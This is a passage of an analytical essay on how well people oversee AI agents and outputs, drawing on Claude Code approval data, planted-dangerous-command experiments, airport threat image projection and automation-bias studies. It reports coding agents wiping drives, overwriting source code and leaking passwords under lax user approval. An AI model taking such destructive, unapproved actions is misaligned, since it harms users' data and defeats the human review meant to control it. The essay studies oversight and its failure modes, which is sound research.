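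The approval rate has also risen from the 93% reported in an earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. If Anthropic counted the same way both times, the rejection rate has fallen by more than half, from 7% to 3%. Users may have become less careful, or the agent may have become better at proposing acceptable commands. Usage data can't show which, but Anthropic also tested people directly by planting a dangerous command in the sessions of 1,053 paid testers.

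### Actions that nobody had to approve

An approval rate leaves out every action the agent could take without asking. Claude Code users can write rules that approve a whole class of commands in advance, and by June 2026, 49.5% of command-line users had written at least one for shell commands. Most of these rules were very broad. Some allowed any command, and many more allowed anything run through a language such as Python. Anthropic considers the two essentially equivalent, since a Python script can delete a folder as easily as a shell command can. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips all permission prompts.

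These settings make the 97% approval rate harder to interpret. If users write rules for the commands they consider routine, the remaining prompts should be riskier than average, and the rate looks more worrying. But users who would have approved everything unread may have turned the prompts off, which would leave the more careful users answering them.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

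The interruptions are weak evidence of watching, though. A user who sees a permission prompt can redirect the agent by rejecting it, but one who has turned the prompts off can only interrupt. Turning prompts off would therefore raise the number of interruptions even if people watched no more closely than before. People also interrupt for different reasons. In Anthropic's breakdown, reproduced in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users still left more than 90% of turns uninterrupted, and the log can't show whether they were watching those turns.

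Anthropic also compared harm in sessions with manual approval and in auto mode. A model graded sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, rating how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a company's live database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

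These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on what the safety systems flag. Suppose people ran 100,000 sessions in each mode, and 63 of each caused serious unrequested harm. If the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the two modes were equally dangerous. This could happen if auto mode sessions run longer and so include more harmless activity that the systems flag.

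Users also chose their own approval mode. Developers who work on live databases may keep manual approval because their mistakes have greater consequences, and they would then do more serious damage than hobbyists even if they read every prompt. The sample included only accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data, and these accounts may differ from the rest.

A command run in "manual approval" mode may not have been reviewed by anyone, because standing permissions still apply. A harmful command may have run under a rule the user wrote weeks earlier. Auto mode sets aside the broadest of these rules, which could explain part of the gap between the two modes. An auditor would need to know which harmful actions had triggered an approval prompt.

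For *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, about coding agents misusing people's files. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness not shown to have caused harm. Agents had wiped whole drives, overwritten source code and leaked passwords.

User review was a factor in 105 of the reports. In 80, users had approved the actions automatically, and in 31, the prompt lacked the information they needed to decide (a few reports involved both). One prompt was a request to run a script called setup.py. The request looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code is in the script. If a reviewer studied that prompt for a minute and then approved it, the log would show a long review, but the reviewer would have had little chance of finding a fault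 without opening the script.

The 290 reports can't show how often this happens, because nobody knows how many sessions they came from, and people are more likely to post about a wiped drive than about a small loss. But they show two ways a log of approvals can miss the problem. The log contains no decisions to examine if users approve actions automatically, and uninformative prompts make the recorded decisions weak evidence of how careful anyone was. Zhong and colleagues propose holding an agent's file changes in a temporary area until the user has seen which files would change. An approval given then would at least concern the effects of the agent's work.

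### Twice the output, no more reverts

Organisations can also examine what happened to items after reviewers approved them. If reviewers stop checking, more faults should get through, and some should be discovered later.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling their output with AI. The average developer's monthly pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews, rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The number of reviewers grew more slowly, so each had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

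The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that a human reviewer commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but approved about twice as many without commenting.

An approval without comments can come from rubber-stamping or from a reviewer who read a good change and had nothing to add. Reviewers may have had less to add because an AI tool had already pointed out the problems. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar decline in other projects, with about half as many human comments per thousand changed lines as in early 2024. The decline affected changes with and without traceable AI use. But comments per line would also fall if changes got longer and reviewers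 left as many comments on each change as before. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, 79% of the merged changes made by people working with AI had received no review or comment from anyone but their creator.

At He's company, the share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change stayed flat or fell slightly. It should have risen if the thinner review had let many more faults through. Each developer made about 1.4 times as many reverts, but their total output grew faster. Developers were also not especially likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix within two weeks.

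This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, as He and colleagues conclude, but it says much less about whether reviewers were inspecting the code. A fault leads to a revert only if the reviewer misses it and somebody later notices. If p is again prevalence, c the catch rate and d the share of missed faults that developers later find and revert, then

reverts per change = p × (1 − c) × d.

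Suppose 5% of changes are faulty, reviewers catch 60% of them, and developers later find and revert half of the rest. Reverts will then equal 1% of changes. If reviewers catch only 20% and developers find only a quarter of the faults that get through, reverts will still equal 1%, although twice as many faults now reach the product. Both rates could easily fall together, because people who read less of the code are less likely to notice its faults. Alternatively, the AI tools may have been writing better code or catching the faults themselves, in which case the company lost little when its reviewers commented less.

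Some faults also take longer to appear than the study period. A security hole or a design that is hard to maintain might not cause trouble for years, but the share of changes labelled as AI-written rose fastest after November 2025, and the data end in April 2026.

Outcomes are even less informative about one person. A reviewer who approves 50 changes a month with a 1% revert rate will have one reverted every two months on average, so an auditor could need years of data to tell a careless reviewer from an unlucky one.

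### When reviewers know about the clock

Suppose a manager notices approvals after 8 seconds and tells reviewers to keep every 600-word output open for at least 150 seconds. Some reviewers will start reading, while others will open the output, answer email, and then approve it without reading it. The log will show 155 seconds for both, so the manager will no longer be able to use short times to identify unread approvals.

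He and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Their own case shows that people don't always game a target. Developers could have doubled their count of changes by splitting each one in two, but the median change grew from 35 lines to 61. A review timer is much easier to game than a target for code because the reviewer can let it run while doing other work.

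Other logged measures are also easy to fake. Reviewers required to open the source document can do so without reading it, and those required to make edits can move a comma. A quota for overrides would reward Reviewer B's random rejections and push a careful reviewer of a good system to reject sound work.

If many reviews end just after the 150-second minimum, reviewers are probably just waiting for the timer to run out. Review times that are the same for short and long outputs would also suggest this. Keeping the minimum secret may help for a while, but reviewers will work it out if managers reprimand everyone who falls below it.

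The auditor can also compare decisions before and after the announcement. If the average review goes from 8 seconds to 155 and reviewers reject and correct more outputs, some of them have probably begun to read. If their decisions don't change, they may be letting the time pass without reading, or reading outputs that contain nothing to correct. To find out which, the auditor would have to make sure some outputs contained faults.

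## Planted threats in airport baggage screening

Since the 1990s, airports have added pictures of weapons to some of the X-rays that security screeners check during live screening, to find out who is looking. Almost none of the passengers' bags contain a weapon, so a screener who approves every bag will nearly always be right.

### How threat image projection works

In 1990, the US Congress told the Federal Aviation Administration to improve the human side of airport security. One of the agency's responses was threat image projection. *Test and Evaluation Plan for Threat Image Projection with the CTX 5000* (Cormier and Fobes, 1996) describes how the agency would test the technique on a scanner that automatically searched checked baggage for explosives. When the scanner raised an alarm, a screener decided whether the threat was real, so these screeners were already reviewing a machine's output.

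At a cabin-baggage checkpoint, software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife, bomb or other banned item at a random position in the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and a message immediately shows whether the item was planted. If it was, the software removes it and the screener examines the bag again, in case it also contains a real weapon. If it wasn't, staff search the bag or test it for traces of explosives. A screener who doesn't press the button in time when an item is planted sees a message that they missed it. The system records each planted item as a hit or a miss, and the share of hits is the screener's catch rate.

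Published accounts put the share of bags with a projected threat image at 1% to 4%. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues report a share of 2.9%, or about one bag in 34, at a European airport they studied for four years. The screeners there knew the system was monitoring them.

Screeners of hold luggage often work out of passengers' sight, so the software can show them an X-ray of an entire bag that isn't there. Some of these fake bags are harmless, which lets the airport measure how often a screener wrongly rejects one. Cabin systems can't measure this properly, because an alarm on a real bag may be correct. This matters because a screener who raised an alarm on every bag would catch every projected threat. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, found that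 individual cabin screeners raised alarms on between 0% and 19% of bags without a projected threat. Some of the differences in their catch rates may therefore reflect how readily they raise alarms more than how well they spot weapons.

### Measuring, training and keeping people alert

Airports use projection to measure screeners, train them and keep them alert. Under European Union rules, screeners whose catch rate falls below a minimum must take extra training and pass a test before they return to work. Some airports also reward or penalise screeners according to their scores.

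Threat image projection trains screeners by showing them weapons they might otherwise never see in their careers and giving them the right answer straight afterwards. It may also help them stay alert, because they have a reason to expect something in the next bag. Cormier and Fobes predicted that without it, screeners would grow reluctant to raise alarms, since nearly every alarm would be false and would cause trouble for somebody.

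These purposes can conflict, because repeating items and revealing the answers is sensible for teaching but weakens a test. At Buser's airport, the average screener saw about 690 projections a year. The software drew them from about 2,000 stored images, which showed at most about 500 different objects, each from four angles. The average screener would therefore see most of the objects at least once a year. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images annually, but screeners could still become familiar with many of the others.

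The average catch rate at the airport rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues could not tell whether screeners had become better at finding weapons or more familiar with the images. The 1996 plan had described a related problem, that the data might not show whether better results came from learning or from motivation. The reason hardly matters to an airport that only wants more weapons found, provided the improvement extends to real weapons, but an auditor needs to know it to interpret the score.

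### How much data one screener's score needs

Some screeners get harder images than others. One may get a large gun on an empty tray, while another gets a thin knife, seen edge-on, behind a laptop. When each screener sees only a few projections, this luck can easily affect scores more than real differences between screeners do.

Hofer and Schwaninger tested whether catch rates reflect stable differences between screeners by comparing each screener's rate on even days with the same screener's rate on odd days. Among 333 cabin screeners, the correlation was only 0.19 with one month of data and 0.33 with seven. Correlations between successive months ranged from 0.32 to 0.58, which the researchers still considered too low for judging individuals.

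The scores of 74 hold-baggage screeners were much more consistent than those of the cabin screeners. Their even-odd correlation was 0.70 after one month and above 0.9 after six. One likely reason is that the hold-baggage images were harder. Almost all the cabin screeners had very high catch rates, so the differences between them were largely chance. The hold-baggage system also showed each bomb in a fixed position in a fixed bag, which made scores depend less on luck.

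Buser and colleagues had far more data, nearly 1.2 million projections seen by 728 screeners. They found that about 100 projections per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores came from real differences between screeners and the rest from error. With projections in 2.9% of bags, a screener has to examine about 3,400 bags to see 100. Psychologists usually accept 0.7 for a first impression or for comparing groups, but recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, for decisions that affect someone's job.

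As scores rose, the test became worse at distinguishing between screeners. Reaching a reliability of 0.7 took 93 projections in the first half-year and 189 in the eighth. By then, 82% of screeners had seen too few projections for a reliability of 0.8, and none had seen the 728 needed for 0.9. An airport can slow this decline by replacing the images that nearly everyone catches, but the average score will then fall even if the screeners are as good as before.

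### Guns on purses and bombs through shoes

The 1996 plan required that projected images have no distinctive feature except the threat, and that screeners report no artefacts (visible signs that an image is artificial). Airports have not achieved this. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate 600 projected images from their own airport, with at least 12 people rating each image. The screeners judged that 24% contained artefacts, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through the solid heel of a shoe, or one tilted at 45 degrees when everything around it lay flat. They also judged that 26% showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would put it. Overall, they found at least one of these faults in 34% of the images.

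Most of the faults arose when the software projected a threat onto loose items in a tray. Screeners found a fault in 65% of those images, but in only 8% of the images where the threat was in a bag or suitcase. They had spent an hour learning about artefacts beforehand, and when asked whether the threat looked artificial, they said so for 14% of the images. Screeners at work may therefore notice artefacts in fewer than 24% of images.

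An obvious artefact could spoil the measurement, because a screener could score well by spotting artefacts instead of weapons. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) tested this by having 83 screeners search X-ray images with and without projected threats. Screeners found threats more easily when the threat lay at an odd angle to the objects around it, but not when it seemed to pass through another object. The researchers suggest that an odd angle attracts the eye before the screener knows what the object is, whereas a screener must already have seen a bomb to notice that it passes through a shoe.

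The misaligned images had little effect on the scores. Riz à Porta and colleagues estimate that without them, the airport's miss rate would rise from 11.7% to 12.8%. The type of bag the threats were placed in made a larger difference. When the researchers left out images of uncluttered baggage, the catch rate was about ten percentage points lower. The software places guns in bags at random, whereas a smuggler would presumably choose a crowded suitcase. A planted fault that looks genuine can therefore still inflate the score if it is somewhere easier to spot than a real one would be.

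### People miss more when there is less to find

Projection is meant to keep screeners alert because of the prevalence effect: people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers search simulated X-rays of bags. When only 1% of the bags contained a target, they missed 30% of the targets. That was about four times their miss rate when half the bags contained one, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

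In a second set of experiments, published in 2007, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, such as having people search in pairs and forcing them to respond more slowly. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one remedy helped people find more rare targets. That remedy was short bursts in which targets were common and people learned after each response whether they had been right, but it also made them raise more false alarms.

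Experienced professionals show the effect too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, mixed 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary work at a hospital's breast-screening service, spread over nine months so that cancer stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read all 100 cases together, with cancer in half of them, they missed 12%. The cancers were the same, so their difficulty cannot explain the gap. The radiologists may also have tried harder in the second reading because they knew they were in a study.

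The surveillance experiment in *Effective threat detection for surveillance* (Gelernter, 2013) used threats that were easy to see. According to Carnegie Mellon University, 108 people watched two hours of video from cameras inside a building, four views at a time. After half an hour of training, they were to click a mouse to call the police if they saw a threat. One group of 36 was shown two threats, another nine and the third 25. The group shown two threats missed about 45% of them, and the group shown 25 missed 25%. Many of the missed threats were blatant, such as someone brandishing a knife.

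The 45% is imprecise because it comes from only 72 chances to spot a threat (36 people with two each). The participants were also counting and classifying the hats that people in the videos wore, which took most of their attention. A guard with nothing else to do might miss fewer threats, but many people who approve an AI system's actions are also doing something else.

### Stopping early, doubting more and pressing too fast

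When targets are rare, people seem both to stop searching sooner and to demand more evidence before they report something. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of research on baggage X-rays, reports that people look at fewer objects in each image as targets become rarer. Some of the extra misses are therefore search errors.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one, by an average of 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from other objects didn't change reliably. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies tended to find the largest shifts and the researchers could not get usable data for more than half of the eligible comparisons.

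Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff (2007) offered a less worrying explanation in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*. After hundreds of images with nothing in them, people get into a rhythm of pressing "no target" and sometimes press it just as they notice one. People caught many of these mistakes when they were allowed to correct their last response. Haste can't be the whole explanation, since forcing people to wait before responding did not remove the effect in Wolfe's experiments. But the finding suggests that letting reviewers take back an approval would be a simple precaution. It also means that people who miss a threat have sometimes inspected the image and pressed the wrong key.

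Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift when people learned after every response whether they had been right. When targets are rare, that feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find, so people learn to expect nothing. Airport screeners, by contrast, see a message when they catch or miss a projection or raise an alarm on an ordinary bag, but not when they correctly pass one. The messages therefore draw their attention to threats rather than to the long run of harmless bags.

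### Planting threats changes the behaviour being measured

If people find a larger share of threats when threats are more common, planting threats should make them better at finding threats. An auditor who plants errors to learn how well people normally check will then overestimate how well they do.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested planted targets with students who searched for a letter T among shapes like the letter L. The T was present in 10% of the ordinary displays. In one part of the experiment, the researchers scattered 50 planted displays, each containing a T, among 250 ordinary ones, which raised the share of displays with a T to 25%. With the planted displays included, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, and their false alarms stayed rare.

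In a second experiment, students searched for both T and O. Those for whom every planted target was the same letter got better at finding that letter but not the other. Eye tracking in a third experiment helped explain why. Students looked first at shapes resembling the letter that the researchers planted most often, so their eyes missed it less often. They did not look at more shapes when the display had no target.

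Letters on a screen are much simpler than luggage, and Becker and colleagues leave open whether planting guns and knives makes people better at finding weapons in general. The narrower result is still a warning for auditors, because an airport that plants mostly guns may produce screeners who are good at finding guns, and then test them on guns. Auditors could learn little from the high score about the screeners' chance of finding an unfamiliar kind of bomb.

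Keeping the planted items secret doesn't solve the problem. In a fourth experiment, some students received no feedback on the planted displays, which looked exactly like the others. They still got better at finding the letter that appeared in most of the planted displays. People adjust to how often they come across a target, whether or not they know it was planted.

How much this matters depends on whether the planting continues. An airport that runs projection all year measures its screeners under their normal working conditions. But suppose a company's reviewers normally catch 70% of an AI system's faults, and catch 85% during a week when an auditor plants many more. The auditor reports 85%, but the reviewers go back to catching 70% once the planting stops.

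The auditor could plant faults as slowly as Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe planted mammograms, so that reviewers hardly notice a change. But then it may take months to collect enough results to judge a department, and years to judge one person. Planting faults faster makes the measurement more precise, but it also changes the behaviour being measured. The airport rate of 1% to 4% is a compromise, and still leaves threats rare. In most of the low-prevalence conditions that Caruso and colleagues analysed, 2% to 5% of images contained targets, and people missed many of those targets.

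There is also some evidence against relying on planted cases to keep people alert. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each mammogram. But a second reader costs more than a planted image and doesn't produce a score for the first reader.

### Sending someone through with a real weapon

Airports and governments also run covert tests, in which someone posing as a passenger tries to take a real banned item through the checkpoint, either in luggage or on the body. Afterwards, the testers discuss the result with the screeners.

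Buser and colleagues compared projection scores with 1,184 covert tests of X-ray screening at the same airport. Screeners found the item in 79% of the covert tests, but they caught just under 90% of projected images in the first years and more than 90% later. An airport that used its projection score to estimate the chance of stopping a real weapon would therefore have overestimated it.

The scores did help predict who would do well. A screener whose projection score was one standard deviation higher than another's had about 1.5 times the odds of finding the item in a covert test. If an average screener finds 79% of items, a screener one standard deviation above the average would find about 85%, and one a standard deviation below would find about 72%. Mitroff and colleagues had earlier found a modest correlation of 0.31 between projection scores and covert test results in one set of data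 and none in another.

Screeners may do better on projections because the software often puts threats in easy places, and because they have seen some of the images before. The covert rate also depends on the testers' choices, and harder hiding places will lower it. At Buser's airport, the odds of finding an item in the hardest covert tests were about an eighth of the odds in the easiest, which is roughly the difference between catching 82% and catching 35%. The airport reviewed its difficulty ratings after it knew each test's result, so it may have rated some tests as hard because the screener had failed. Neither the projection rate nor the covert rate is the true chance of stopping a terrorist, who would choose a hiding place for their own reasons.

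Much worse results have come from the United States. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate of as much as 95% for baggage screeners, a figure from a 2015 ABC News report on undercover tests by the Department of Homeland Security. This figure isn't directly comparable with a projection score and doesn't show that projection is worthless. Projection tests only whether a screener spots an item on the X-ray, but a covert test can also fail because a colleague searched the bag badly or overlooked something under the tester's clothes. Outsiders can't easily make a fairer comparison, because the US government restricts access to its projection results as sensitive security information.

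Covert tests are too rare to grade individual screeners. The screeners in Buser's comparison had an average of 2.5 covert tests each, compared with more than 1,000 projections. An excellent screener may fail one test out of two because it was a very hard case. But covert tests are the better check on whether projection scores are valid, because they use real objects that somebody has deliberately hidden.

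Covert tests also guard against a habit that projection could create. A screener who has only seen projected weapons at work may come to treat the message that a bag contains no projection as an all-clear. After an alarm, that message should worry them more, because whatever they saw is really in the bag.

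## Planted errors in the review of AI outputs and agent actions

A developer who answers an AI agent's permission prompts has much the same job as a baggage screener, because almost everything they check is harmless but a rare item could do serious damage. In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment that planted one dangerous command in each of 1,053 coding sessions.

### One dangerous command per session

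Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work in an environment built for the study rather than on their own projects. The testers knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not that the evaluation concerned their answers to permission prompts. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the text on the screen had changed.

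Only 143 testers refused the command, a catch rate of 13.6%, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. Auto mode, the automated check that now replaces most of these prompts, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only six that the check allowed. We can fill in the rest by subtraction:

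| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers refused about 15% of the commands that the check blocked, but only about 5% of those it allowed (6 of 116). They would have refused about 16 of the 116 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the check's. Perhaps the commands that the check allowed also looked more harmless to people. Anthropic did not report how many different commands it used, so the 116 could also be mostly repeats of one or two that were hard to recognise.

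A company may want a person to review whatever an automated check lets through. Because of this overlap, adding that person in the experiment would have raised the number of commands stopped only from 937 to 943.

A company could instead ask people whether to allow the commands that the check has blocked. If they behaved like the testers, they would approve 800 of the 937. Claude Code already does something like this. It sometimes asks the user for permission after a block, and it returns to ordinary prompts after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Users may be more careful with a command that the software has just blocked, but the experiment did not test this. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

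### Why a tester might approve it

A tester who approved the planted command may have rubber-stamped it without reading it, or may have read it and failed to see the danger. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of how developers work with coding agents, cites earlier research which found that people do not necessarily understand a permission request just because it is on their screen. In a chart published with the results, Anthropic calls the testers "paid developers", so many of them could presumably recognise an obviously destructive command. The researchers could have checked this by telling a second group to look for dangerous commands and counting how many the group found.

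Other testers may have understood the command and approved it because nothing of their own was at risk. Someone who wouldn't let an agent wipe their own laptop might let it wipe a test machine. The study environment could therefore have lowered the catch rate, perhaps by a lot. Being evaluated could have made testers more careful, but those who thought the study was about coding may have checked the code carefully and hurried through the prompts.

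The experiment's other limits affect what the 13.6% means, though they would not have made anyone less likely to refuse the command. Anthropic did not report how often testers refused harmless prompts. Claude Code users in general approve 97% of prompts and refuse 3%. If the testers refused harmless prompts at that rate, they were more than four times as likely to refuse the dangerous one, and at least some of them must have been reading the prompts. If they refused 13% of all prompts, they were doing little better than Reviewer B, who rejects outputs at random.

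The check's 89% needs the same comparison, because software that blocked every command would score 100%. Anthropic reports that at Gusto, one of its customers, about 10% of sessions include at least one block. That figure suggests the check does not constantly interrupt people, but it does not measure how many blocks were justified.

Each tester saw only one planted command, so the experiment cannot show whether some testers were better than others at catching them. One tester in seven might have caught nearly every dangerous command and the others none, or every tester might have had about a one-in-seven chance of catching each one. A company could find careful people and give them the riskiest work only in the first case. The advantage of planting a single command was that testers could not learn from earlier ones to expect more.

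Anthropic published the experiment to justify making auto mode the default. That motive cannot have made the testers less attentive, but Anthropic chose the test. It designed the check to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, then compared it with people on clearly dangerous commands. People might do better, relative to the check, on a command that looks routine but that they know is dangerous for their own project.

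### The fall after fifty prompts

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts. The use of a test machine cannot explain this drop by itself, because the machine mattered just as little early in the session. Ignorance cannot explain it either, because testers would not forget in one afternoon what a destructive command looks like. The check blocked about the same share of commands throughout a session, which suggests that the later commands were not harder to recognise.

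The most natural explanation is that testers paid less attention as harmless prompts accumulated. People also pay less attention to warnings they see repeatedly, according to research cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval*. The prevalence effect seen in baggage screening may contribute too.

However, each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people. If sessions had a time limit, testers who read every prompt slowly may not have reached a 51st prompt, and the late group would contain more people who had been approving quickly from the start. The catch rate could then fall even if no tester became less attentive. Anthropic did not report how it chose where to plant the commands. It could test this explanation by comparing catch rates for early and late commands only among testers who answered a similar total number of prompts.

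The 5% figure is also based on few refusals. If the catch rate was never above 17%, the late group cannot have included many more than 300 testers, because a larger group would have pulled the overall rate below 13.6%. So at most about 15 people refused a late command. That is enough to suggest that the refusal rates for early and late commands really differ, but not to estimate by how much. Ordinary users refuse 3% of all prompts, so a 5% refusal rate would mean that people were hardly distinguishing dangerous commands from safe ones.

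### Wrong digits and broken rules

People who are clearly looking at an item can still miss an error in it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) paid 2,784 crowdworkers to check greenhouse gas figures from company reports. Each worker saw ten tables, one at a time, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, and marked the figure correct or incorrect. The researchers had written the figures themselves, basing the wrong ones on mistakes that language models had made in earlier work. They scored workers on the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

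Workers caught 82% of the figures with a simple copying mistake, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of the figures that came from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They caught only 31% of the figures that broke a rule about what to count, such as the rule that a figure must cover the whole company, although those rules were printed at the bottom of every screen.

We can use the easy copying mistakes to estimate how many misses were due to rubber-stamping. Workers who accept a figure without reading it will miss any copying mistake in it, so they rubber-stamped at most 18% of the figures with copying mistakes. They couldn't tell what kind of mistake a figure contained before examining it, so they presumably rubber-stamped the other figures at about the same rate. If so, at least 51 percentage points of the 69% miss rate for figures that broke a rule came from workers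 who did some checking. They may have only compared the figure with the table, or read the rules and misunderstood them.

Timings would not have revealed which workers had missed an error. Workers spent an average of 54 seconds on screens with a wrong figure and 55 on screens with a correct one, and they spent the same time whether their answer was right or wrong. A bonus of 75 pence for the most accurate tenth of workers did not improve accuracy. Beck and colleagues suggest that the workers may already have been doing their best, but acknowledge that the bonus may have been too small.

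The workers also rejected correct figures. One depended on the difference between two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity, and only 21% of workers accepted it.

Workers rejected fewer figures, both faulty and sound, when they also had to type in the correct figure for each one they marked wrong. Their overall accuracy did not fall, because accepting more sound figures offset the extra faulty ones they let through. Beck and colleagues recommend having one group judge the figures and another correct them, so that nobody can save effort by accepting a mistake.

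Workers who were more sceptical of AI caught more of the wrong figures, wrongly rejected more of the correct ones, and were more accurate overall. But more than half of the scored figures were wrong, so being quick to reject improved accuracy. In a queue where 2% of outputs are faulty, the same tendency could easily make a reviewer less accurate.

Every worker saw a suggested figure, so the experiment cannot show whether the suggestions caused the mistakes. Workers who had to find the figures in the tables without a suggestion might have made the same mistakes.

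### Mammograms with altered advice

Radiologists can also drop a correct answer after checking the mammogram themselves. In *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, first alone, then with an AI system's advice, and finally with the advice and a heatmap. The AI graded how suspicious each mammogram looked, using categories like the BI-RADS ones radiologists use. The heatmap coloured the areas the AI had relied on. The sessions were at least a month apart.

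In a mammography study, researchers secretly moved 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category, enough to make them wrong but not absurd. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that readers followed the altered advice in 65 of the 180 cases (36%) where they saw it before making their own decision. In another 180 cases, they read the mammogram before seeing the AI's advice, and in 61 of those (34%) they changed a correct answer to the AI's wrong one.

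The 36% probably overstates the AI's influence, because some readers would have chosen the altered category anyway. Unaided readers were right 86% of the time on the mammograms whose advice the researchers had not altered. The 34% doesn't have this problem, because those readers had already recorded the right answer. They had evidently examined the image before they accepted the AI's advice, but some may have switched to the AI's answer without looking at the image again.

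Adding the heatmap cut both rates by about half, to 18% and 17%. A heatmap shows the reader which tissue the advice is based on, which makes advice based on irrelevant tissue easier to doubt. But the heatmap session always came last, when the radiologists were seeing the same mammograms for the third time, so memory or practice may explain part of the improvement.

The two least experienced radiologists followed the altered advice in 42% of the cases where they saw it first, compared with 30% for the two most experienced. The researchers urge caution because these groups are so small. They also don't treat their figures as estimates of how often radiologists go wrong in real screening, since half of the mammograms showed cancer and a working system would make far fewer mistakes.

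An earlier mammography experiment found much lower catch rates. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested categories that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists chose the right category for 82% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

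Those ten correct suggestions may have taught the radiologists to trust the system. Beck and colleagues tested a similar idea by making the first three figures all correct for some workers and all wrong for others, and found no effect on how the workers judged the later figures. But three figures may be too few to build much trust, and the workers had no professional reason to care how good the system was.

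Taib's readers caught 39% of the cancers that their AI had missed, a rate between those in these two experiments. All three teams studied mammograms, but their readers' catch rates ranged from about 20% to about 65%.

### Wrong advice from a machine or a colleague

Researchers often call it automation bias when people accept an AI's mistake. Qazi and colleagues concluded that physicians showed this bias in a randomised trial in Pakistan, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They gave 44 physicians six fictional cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, and could choose to consult diagnostic recommendations from ChatGPT. The researchers left the recommendations unaltered for half the physicians and put deliberate errors into three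 of the six for the other half.

According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), physicians had to list three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, their top choice and the next steps, rather than simply accept or reject a recommendation. Physicians whose recommendations were all sound scored 85% on average, and those whose recommendations included faulty ones scored 73%. The top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

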